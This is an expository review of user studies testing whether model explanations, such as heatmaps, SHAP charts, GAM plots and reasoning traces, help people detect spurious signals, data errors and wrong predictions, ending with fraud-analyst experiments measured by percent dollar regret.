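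In a user study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The median ratings were as follows.

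| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty model, and that with a warning only TCAV did. Both statements match the table, but it less clearly supports their broader conclusion that the methods are ineffective for finding unknown signals.

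Among people who were not warned, those who saw only predictions rated the faulty model 4, and those who saw any of the three types of explanation rated it 3. Adebayo and colleagues report all three lower ratings as statistically significant. The explanations thus reduced people's confidence in the faulty model, but only to the middle of the scale.

The ratings of the sound model help show whether people had detected the shortcut or just become more doubtful in general. People who saw influence functions also gave the sound model a 3, so they were less confident in both models and could not tell them apart. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound model kept its 4. People who saw these explanations rated it one point higher than the model with the shortcut, whereas people who saw only predictions rated the two models the same.

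"Ineffective" is therefore accurate for influence functions in this study, but "insufficient" would be better for SmoothGrad and TCAV. A one-point drop might lead a careful company to run more tests, but it would not stop a release by itself. The scores are also medians on a five-point scale, so a modest shift in opinion can move them by a whole point or not at all.

The warning had less effect than the paper's emphasis on known signals suggests. The gap between ratings of the sound and faulty models was one point for both SmoothGrad and TCAV, with or without the warning. Among participants who saw TCAV, those who were warned rated the faulty model lower, at 2, but also rated the sound model lower, at 3. The warning seems to have made them more sceptical overall rather than better at telling the models apart. Warned participants who saw only predictions preferred the faulty model, rating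 it 4 and the sound model 3.

These results may not apply to professional debugging, for two reasons. First, Adebayo and colleagues write about practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Second, some of the participants who gave the faulty dog classifier a 3 may have seen the problem and not minded it. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

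### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

Adebayo and colleagues had assessed heatmaps more favourably in their 2020 paper. They placed all the birds in a training set against a sky and all the dogs against a bamboo forest. The resulting network correctly classified 97% of pictures showing only the backgrounds, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. They compared 15 kinds of heatmap with a reference heatmap of the background, and the similarity scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. They concluded that heatmaps can diagnose this kind of bug.

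In that test, the researchers knew what the signal was, had a reference heatmap of where it should appear, and used test pictures that contained it, so they were testing whether an explanation could confirm a known signal. Someone who suspects that a model relies on backgrounds can likewise pick suitable pictures and check. The 2022 paper recommends using pictures that contain the suspected signal and requesting the explanation for the class the signal is tied to. A user who has no suspicion could follow either recommendation only by luck.

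The 2020 paper also included a study with people, and it shows that the difference is one of degree. Fifty-four people, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning, played the part of quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The paper describes instructions that covered the breeds and the interface but not the backgrounds. With the plain gradient and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the faulty model and 4 for the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. The two-point gap for SmoothGrad was twice the gap in the later study.

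The participants had more experience than those in 2022, but the conspicuous signal probably helped too. It filled the background of every picture they saw, whereas a small tag on an X-ray is much easier to miss. Most participants reported that the heatmap did not highlight the part they expected. For the other bugs in the study, such as a model trained on random labels, participants mostly rejected the model because its predictions were visibly wrong. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the heatmaps helped.

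*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) did include such a group, and its results also favour heatmaps when the background is the problem. The study used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied examples of its predictions and then predicted its output on new pictures without seeing explanations. After three training sessions, people who had trained with heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without explanations. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong, the Grad-CAM group scored 54.1% and the group without explanations 58.8%. Heatmaps helped people learn a simple rule about which part of an image the classifier used, but did not help them learn why a strong classifier made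 assorted mistakes.

In their main study, Sixt and colleagues invented two block-shaped animals that differ in the position of their legs, and made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal too. The task fell between confirming a suspected shortcut and discovering an unknown one, because they did not tell the 240 participants which attributes mattered but asked them about each of five named attributes. People who saw only pictures sorted by the model's output answered 80.8% of these questions correctly. People who saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step until the model's output changes, scored 84.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Those who saw automatically discovered concepts scored about 32%, worse than guessing.

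Counterfactuals raised the share of people who correctly identified colour as relevant from 59.2% to 82.3%, but lowered the share who correctly dismissed the background from 95.8% to 79.0%. The average does not show this decline, which occurred because the altered pictures also changed the background slightly. As with the false alarms in the tag experiment, an explanation that makes real signals easier to notice may make irrelevant ones easier to notice too. These participants also had a list of candidate attributes to consider, which the engineer with the arthritis model would not have.

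### A program in place of the reader

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. They tested this without human participants, by training a second classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a faulty or a sound network.

For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple pictures of shapes. Explanations from 70 networks of each kind served to train the second classifier, and explanations from the other 30 of each kind served to test it. The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of faulty and sound networks, the lowest average error (measured in bits) that any such classifier can reach is

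$$\ell_{\min}=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(P_{\text{faulty}},\,P_{\text{sound}}\big)$$

where *P* stands for the distribution of explanations from each kind of network. *D*<sub>JS</sub>, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues used plain accuracy as the score. A score of 0.5 is chance.

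Every method Cardozo and colleagues tested beat chance. Using heatmaps, the second classifier identified faulty networks with 98.7% to 100% accuracy on a dataset of coloured 3D shapes, depending on the signal, and 71.7% to 83.1% on a dataset of flat shapes. Across both datasets, accuracy was 67.5% to 88.7% with training examples and 56.9% to 74.4% with concepts. With the 3D shapes, the classifier could detect the fault even from heatmaps for clean pictures of classes unrelated to the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person might have used.

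This is good evidence that the explanations contain the information, but the signal was "unknown" only in a limited sense. The second classifier never received a description of it, but had trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same planted signal, all labelled as faulty, so it had ample opportunity to learn the signal's effects. The engineer has one network and no labels. The two papers are therefore compatible, since a simulated user may find traces of a fault that a person would miss.

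Their criticism of the three measures is more damaging. They tested the measures on heatmaps of random noise, which contain no information about any network. The noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known signal, higher than any real method in the tag experiments, and 0.996 on each of the other two measures. Adebayo and colleagues had found that random pictures score close to 0. The results probably differ because the two teams prepared their pictures differently. This suggests that scores from different set-ups are not comparable and that a high known-signal score needs to be compared with a random baseline.

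### Tests since 2025

Recent work has moved towards automating the search for shortcuts in vision models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that is given a vision model and an object, such as a vase, and proposes features the model might rely on. The agent generates or edits pictures to test each idea, then checks whether its conclusion predicts the model's response to new pictures. If the prediction fails, it starts again. The agent uses these experiments instead of heatmaps, and can create pictures with a feature that a user's own test set might lack.

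The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with planted preferences, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds on a beach. Instead of training these preferences into the models, they combined an ordinary object detector with a second detector that lowered the score when the chosen feature was missing. This creates a cleaner fault than a network would normally learn. The agent's conclusions became more accurate with each round of checking and were more accurate than those of agents that did no checking.

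The agent was less accurate when a model had unusual preferences, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues suspect that biases in the language model limited the ideas the agent tried. The agent found both features in 80% of cases when a model needed the two together, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. These tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer agents would probably do better.

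The agent also found preferences that nobody had planted. CLIP, a widely used model that links pictures and text, recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These findings can't be checked against a known answer, but the models scored new pictures higher when the feature was present. Li and colleagues leave it to practitioners to judge whether such a preference is harmful, and did not test how well practitioners can judge this.

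Other projects look for shortcuts inside the network. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a method that maps how concepts within a vision model depend on one another and flags those that rarely accompany an object in unbiased data. Without human annotation, the method produced candidate shortcuts for two ImageNet classes, freight cars and hummingbirds. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a way to find candidate shortcuts in trained models without labels for the bias. Its introduction notes that most methods for removing shortcuts assume someone has already identified them.

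That assumption also affects newer tests with people. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants marked the concepts that an image classifier should not use. They had read in their instructions that these models pick up shortcuts, such as recognising wolves by the snow behind them. The researchers had also added some possibly spurious concepts to the list for one of the two models. The participants knew there was something to find and roughly what it would look like, so their results can't show what someone would notice without a warning.

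## Data scientists looking for data errors with interpretability tools

Many participants in the studies so far were students or crowd workers. Data scientists check data and models for a living, and they can use interpretability tools, which chart how a model uses each feature. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists could use these charts to find errors in a dataset.

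### Planted errors in census data

The researchers asked six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built these problems into a public dataset from the 1994 US census and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven employees with machine learning experience explored the data and one of the models in a notebook.

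Six of the eleven used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is a sum of one curve per feature:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Here *p* is the probability of a high income, β<sub>0</sub> is a constant, each *x<sub>j</sub>* is a feature such as age, and *f<sub>j</sub>* is the curve for that feature. A curve can take almost any shape, but it depends on only one feature, so the tool can plot it. The plots show the model itself rather than an approximation of it. The other five participants had a black-box model and charts of the scores that SHAP computes after training.

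One planted error imitated a common way of filling in missing values. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average in the data. Suppose, for example, that the data includes 2,500 high earners, and that 80 of the 250 people aged 38 are among them. Changing the age of another 250 high earners to 38 raises the share of high earners at that age from 32% to 66%, which creates a sharp spike in the age curve.

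| Problem | What participants saw | Noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed separately | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
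| Too few examples | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 |

The two high counts have little to do with finding errors in charts. Nearly everyone doubted a model trained on 1994 data when asked about it directly, and most people saw that 20 examples were too few. Participants found the four problems in the data itself in 11 of 44 chances, an average of one problem each.

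The scoring was also generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing. Questions such as how age related to income also directed participants to the affected feature. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Some participants noticed the spike but rationalized it. One said of age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test and was satisfied when it agreed with SHAP. But the test used the same corrupted ages, so the agreement was no evidence that the data were sound.

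Both participants treated a description of the model as a fact about people's incomes. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes the same mistake in published business research, where authors use SHAP or LIME scores as evidence about real-world relationships.

### Trust in the tool itself

Several participants trusted the tools without fully understanding them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another did not fully understand SHAP values but knew SHAP was popular, and assumed there was a good reason for showing them. A third had never seen such charts and trusted the GAM tool more because it seemed so transparent. But two participants made little use of the tools. These remarks come from only eleven people, so they can't show how common each reason is.

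Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people who had experience with machine learning. They randomly assigned each person to see either normal or scrambled versions of GAM or SHAP charts, which made four groups of 46 to 51 people. In the scrambled charts, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. Participants saw ready-made results and could not explore the data themselves.

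Scrambling the charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were responding to more than the charts' appearance. But it did not significantly affect how ready they thought the model was for deployment, or how often they voiced suspicions. Across the four groups, 18.3% rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% were neutral. The remaining two-thirds considered it ready, although about half of participants had seen scrambled charts.

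Only 5.6% of people accurately described the score axis on charts of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the axis at all, and often took the scores to be the model's predictions. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They also tended to be less confident in the explanations and the model, but these correlations were weak, at −0.17 and −0.27 respectively.

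Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, varied how many impressive-looking charts people saw about a model. The model predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The charts were accurate but did not reveal this rule. Of 83 crowd workers, those who saw the most charts were the most satisfied with the explanation and agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others.

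Neither part of the 2020 study had a group without a tool, so the study can't show whether the tools helped or harmed. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in an experiment with 119 practitioners. People with static GAM or SHAP charts spent one-fifth as much time on the task as people without an interpretability tool, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. The researchers attribute this to satisficing, meaning that people stopped looking once a plausible chart gave them an answer that seemed good enough.

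### Cognitive load and its measurement

Another possible explanation is that reading the charts took so much mental effort, or cognitive load, that the data scientists had less attention left for noticing errors. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the task, from extraneous load, which comes from poor presentation. Deciding whether incomes could really peak at 38 is intrinsic load, while working out what an axis labelled "Shap value" means is extraneous load.

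Researchers estimate load from the time people take, the errors they make or their own ratings. The most common rating scale is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Connecting the Dots* (2026) reproduces its six questions, which cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration.

Time, errors and self-ratings are all imperfect measures of load. Someone who takes a long time may be struggling or being careful, and someone who finishes quickly may have found the task easy or stopped too soon. Errors have many causes besides load. Self-ratings depend on people knowing how well they are coping, and someone who never noticed an error may report that the task was easy.

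Different items on the scale can also give opposite results. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), 13 people rated a personalised assistant slightly higher than a standard one on mental demand (5.31 against 5.00) but slightly lower on effort (4.38 against 4.53).

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and listed only five that measured workload. In the 2020 survey, which did measure it, people with GAM charts reported a lower workload than people with SHAP charts and also read the charts more accurately.

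### Apartments with too many bathrooms

The best-known evidence that explanations can overload people comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers in total, who estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a model. The simpler version of the model used two features:

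$$\text{price}=\$350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+\$1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-\$260{,}000$$

The other version used eight features and gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments. In the first experiment, about 250 people saw each version with its workings visible, and about 250 others saw each as a black box. Another 252 people had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

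People practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers had made up the last apartment, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicted a price of $1,516,000. With one bathroom instead of three, its prediction would have been $816,000, which is $700,000 less.

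People who could see how the two-feature model worked were clearly the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature black box, although following the model exactly would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see how the model worked gave estimates closer to its inflated price than people who could not.

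The researchers treat this as a failure to detect the model's mistake. The evidence is indirect, because they measured how far people's estimates differed from the model's and did not ask whether anyone had noticed a problem. The results were also less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the model's workings made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's, but people who saw the workings gave estimates further from the actual sale price.

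The effect on the three-bathroom apartment was small. Dividing the difference between two groups by the spread within them gives a standardised effect size, *d*, which can be calculated from the reported test statistic *t* and the group sizes:

$$d=t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

The results are effect sizes for how much closer people stayed to the model's price when they could see how it worked. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

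| Experiment | What people did before their final estimate | Effect size, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices, 1,250 people | Guessed the model's prediction | 0.19 |
| 2: Prices cut to one-tenth, 750 people | Guessed the model's prediction | 0.34 |
| 3: New York prices, 1,000 people | Gave their own estimate before learning of the model | 0.01, not significant |
| 4: No warning, 397 people | Saw the prediction without guessing it | 0.37 |
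| 4: Warning, 403 people | Saw the prediction and a warning about the odd layout | 0.00, not significant |

### Overload or anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the visible model distracted people from the apartment itself. But they also consider anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates near a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses about the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. Those who knew the formula could guess the inflated price correctly, which gave them a high anchor. Those with a black box tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low and had a lower anchor.

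In the third experiment, everyone gave their own estimate before hearing about the model, and the difference disappeared. Anchoring could explain this, because everyone now had their own estimate as the anchor, but so could overload, because people had already looked carefully at each apartment before they saw any formula.

The fourth experiment is more informative because the difference returned even though people no longer guessed the model's prediction and so had no guess to anchor on. Anchoring on one's own guess therefore can't be the whole explanation. Everyone saw the model's actual prediction, but it was the same number for both groups, so it could cause a difference only if the formula made people take it more seriously.

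The fourth experiment also tested a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, both groups departed further from the model's price, and the difference between them vanished. This suggests that people who saw the workings had overlooked the layout. On another made-up apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the effect shrank from 0.35 to 0.16 and was no longer significant. However, the warning also told people to take the layout into account, so it may have worked partly as an instruction to distrust the price.

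Another weakness in the evidence for overload is that the researchers found no strong effect of the number of features on whether people noticed mistakes. If overload were the cause, the mistake should have been much harder to notice with the eight-feature formula, which contains far more numbers than the two-feature one. They dropped the eight-feature version from the last experiment, but an unplanned analysis showed that the visible eight-feature model led to the worst estimates on ordinary apartments. None of the four experiments measured mental effort.

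The formula clearly drew attention away from the odd layout, but overload may not be the reason. People may have had capacity to spare and stopped checking because the formula seemed to explain the price. That would be closer to the satisficing that Kaur, Conrad and colleagues propose, and it would better fit the short times in their experiment.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Even simple-looking explanations can distract people. For *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), Im, Andreas and Zhou recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience for two tasks. In one, participants chose which of two image classifiers was more likely to detect a train or bus correctly. The researchers had made one classifier faulty by training it on pictures of cars, vans and trucks labelled as trains and buses. In the other task, participants predicted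 whether blurring part of a picture would change a classifier's output.

Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Others saw an "oracle", an artificial heatmap that the researchers drew using simple rules. In the first task, the difference between the two classifiers' oracle heatmaps always indicated the right answer.

No heatmap improved accuracy significantly. People chose the better classifier 67.8% of the time without explanations, 75.6% with the oracle throughout, and 48.9% with SmoothGrad throughout. The drop with SmoothGrad fell just short of statistical significance. Each of the seven groups had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit. The oracle result is still surprising, because someone who understood its rules could have answered every question correctly.

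In the blurring task, if the classifier had found no train or bus in the original picture, blurring did not change its answer. In their written comments, 83.3% of participants without explanations described this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those given SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM heatmaps. Some of the heatmap users instead proposed elaborate theories, such as that the classifier detected streaks of similar colour. The heatmaps apparently led people to study individual pictures and miss a simple pattern visible in the outputs alone.

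### Long explanations in words

Language models can now explain themselves in ordinary prose, which avoids the problem of unreadable axes. But many also write a long step-by-step reasoning trace before the final answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, measured how demanding these traces are to read. Each of the 100 participants, in groups of 25, saw five questions with answers and one type of explanation. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, raw traces from DeepSeek R1 scored 4.65 for mental demand and 4.58 for frustration, while summaries of under 100 words scored 2.87 and 2.04. The participants only rated the texts, so the study doesn't show whether the summaries helped anyone find mistakes.

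People diagnosing errors in traces made similar complaints in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). They described long traces as repetitive and poorly structured, and struggled to follow the reasoning when the model corrected itself. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in explanations of moral judgements and found that people noticed missing steps only 40% of the time. They were better at noticing contradictions and invented facts, which appear in the text. A confident tone made people less likely to detect errors.

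People can find prose explanations less demanding than visual ones such as highlights. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compares explanations written by a language model with highlighted words in a task of identifying fake reviews. Participants preferred the written explanations on all six qualities measured, including cognitive load, where the advantage was smallest (*d* = 0.66). All six measures were based on participants' opinions.

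### Showing less, later or with a warning

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but did not test this. In the closest test with practitioners, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues gave some participants interactive dashboards, expecting them to think more carefully if they could explore the model themselves. These participants also gave less accurate answers than people without a tool, and reported more effort and poorer usability than those with static charts.

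Breaking a long explanation into steps has better support. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to check solutions to school mathematics problems. Some read plain text, while others used one of three interactive layouts, such as a diagram of the steps. Plain-text readers correctly judged 73.5% of the solutions, compared with 80.6% to 85.6% for the interactive layouts. Plain-text readers took 64.7 seconds per problem and diagram users took 57.9, but differences in time between pairs of layouts were not significant.

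Those accuracy figures should be read with care because the researchers planted an error in nine of every ten solutions. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any layout. Success at finding the faulty step is better evidence, and it rose from 66.1% with plain text to 85.2% with the diagram. The layouts also added a summary and coloured variables, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from revealing less at a time. Schröppel similarly divides reasoning into steps that a reader can check separately, and reports that users found this format more useful and easier to use.

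Another option is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the model's. The third apartment experiment supports this, but only when compared with earlier experiments that also differed in other ways. The warning about odd layouts has stronger support, because the researchers randomly assigned people to see it or not. But they had made up the odd apartments, so they knew when to show the warning. A real warning system would have to recognise unusual cases, and would sometimes miss them or raise false alarms.

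Users may also ignore the warnings. In *MUSE* (2026), people used a tool that warned them about possible problems while they supervised AI agents doing data-science work. The agents' most frequent mistakes, none of which were planted, were unchecked assumptions about how the data were organised (56%) and failing to inspect missing data (16%). Yet users paid less attention to warnings about the meaning and organisation of the data than to other kinds. They revised the work in response to two of these warnings and asked a question about one.

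## Fraud analysts reviewing real transactions

In two experiments on payment fraud, the same three professional analysts reviewed past orders from an online retailer with help from the model the retailer already used. Some of the orders had turned out to be fraudulent. These experiments needed no planted errors, unlike the census study, which tested real data scientists on them.

The model gives every order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system automatically approves orders that score below 500, which are 82.1% of the total, and declines those above 617, another 3.2%. Analysts review the orders in between, plus some that the retailer's own rules flag, so they mostly see cases where the model is unsure. Their job is to notice when the model is wrong about a particular order, not to repair the model. An explanation might help by showing that a high score is based on something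 harmless.

### Half the orders fraudulent

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the earlier experiment with 1,300 orders from November 2019. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each order. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

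The researchers chose the orders so that exactly half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline.

| What analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
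| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The model's score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy by 11 points, to barely better than a coin toss. Jesus and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model is so uncertain about the orders that people review. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points, which the researchers list among their main findings, but the analysts were still most accurate with no help from the model. None of the gains from explanations was statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level the researchers used, and they had planned the sample to detect a difference of 15 points.

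SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME often gave different reasons for the same score. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two for helping them decide faster.

### Four requirements for a realistic test

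Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with a different design. Their team included several of the researchers from 2021. They argue that a test of an explanation's practical value must meet four requirements:

- **Real task:** participants do the job as they would at work, and the researchers measure what the organisation cares about.
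- **Real data:** the cases come from the setting where people will use the explanations.
- **Real users:** the participants have the relevant expertise and do this job in practice.
- **Sound inference:** the study has enough data, the right comparison groups and a valid analysis, so that it can isolate what the explanation adds.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, listed three requirements: a real problem, real data and a well-defined study with real users. Making inference a separate requirement is useful because even a fully realistic study may not show what the explanations contributed.

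*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports a test in which 14 regulatory analysts from two securities bureaus looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Analysts who received a model's evidence reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases than those with standard tools, and worked 43.1% faster. But the study had no group that saw the model's verdict without the evidence, so the verdict alone might have produced most of the gain.

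The 2021 fraud experiment had that baseline, along with professional users and real orders. Amarasinghe and colleagues objected mainly to the task and the measure of success. Analysts at the retailer can pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer, and only about 15% of the orders they review are fraudulent. Measuring accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, whatever the size of the order.

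### Percent dollar regret

To measure what the retailer cares about, Amarasinghe and colleagues defined percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. It combines the costs of the two kinds of mistake.

When the retailer approves a legitimate order worth *v* dollars, it earns *v* now and expects a further λ*v* from the customer's future business. If an analyst wrongly declines the order, the customer may pay another way, but the retailer loses the sale with probability β and the customer with probability δ, so the expected loss is (β + δλ)*v*. Approving a fraudulent order loses α*v*, which covers the refund, the goods, the card processor's charges, and the risks of attracting more fraud and penalties. Declining a fraudulent order neither earns nor loses anything.

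Added up over all orders, this gives

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,D+\alpha F}{(1+\lambda)\,L}$$

where *D* is the total value of the legitimate orders that analysts declined, *F* is the total value of the fraudulent orders they approved, and *L* is the total value of all the legitimate orders.

The researchers set β at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and λ at 3, and counted α as a loss of 3. So each dollar of legitimate orders wrongly declined costs $0.80, each dollar of fraud approved costs $3, and each dollar of legitimate orders is worth $4 in all. They chose these values partly by consulting the analysts after the experiment, which leaves some room for choice, but they report that their findings held when they varied the values.

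Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, review the same 20 orders. Seventeen are legitimate and worth $100 each, and three are fraudulent and worth $400 each. The possible revenue is 4 × $1,700 = $6,800. Each analyst makes only two mistakes, so both are 90% accurate. Ana declines two legitimate orders and loses 0.8 × $200 = $160, a regret of 2.4%. Ben approves two fraudulent orders and loses 3 × $800 = $2,400, a regret of 35.3%. Ben's mistakes cost 15 times as much as Ana's because approving fraud loses 3.75 times as much per dollar as declining a legitimate order, and the fraudulent orders are 4 times as large.

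Accuracy is an especially poor guide to performance when fraud is rare. At a fraud rate of 15%, someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition of the 2022 experiment. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders were worth the same on average, that person's regret would be about 13%, compared with 8.9% to 11.6% for the analysts, so the analysts would do better by the retailer's measure.

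### The results at the real fraud rate

The new experiment had seven conditions with 500 orders each, all new to the analysts. Fraud occurred at its actual rate of 15%, and analysts could approve, decline or escalate. Besides the three explanation methods, the researchers tested two kinds of fake explanation, one listing randomly picked features and the other listing irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address. If the fakes worked as well as the real explanations, any benefit would come from having an explanation on the screen, not from what it contained.

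The researchers assumed that a senior analyst always reaches the right decision but takes 600 seconds, and they included this time in their averages. The last column below excludes it to show roughly how long the three analysts themselves spent on an order.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Mean time | Without escalation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79 s | 44 s |
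| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51 s | 38 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67 s | 48 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 66 s | 49 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 58 s | 42 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56 s | 49 s |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62 s | 53 s |

The score helped this time, cutting the average decision time by 28 seconds and raising accuracy by almost six points. Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations, so the saving depends heavily on the assumed 600 seconds per escalation. The analysts' reviewing time fell by only about six seconds. Regret hardly changed, because the score mainly stopped analysts from declining legitimate orders, and they still missed about half of the fraud.

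None of the three explanation methods significantly improved regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter by about 14, both statistically significant. Slightly more escalations explain some of the slowdown, but around ten seconds was extra reviewing time. LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition and also the highest regret. Those differences could be chance, but they show that the two measures can easily rank the same methods in opposite orders.

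The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones, even though analysts rated the information they had as much worse with fake explanations than with no explanation at all. Real explanations made the analysts more confident but did not improve their decisions. Analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with only the order details and 24% with the score, and real explanations raised this by at least another ten points.

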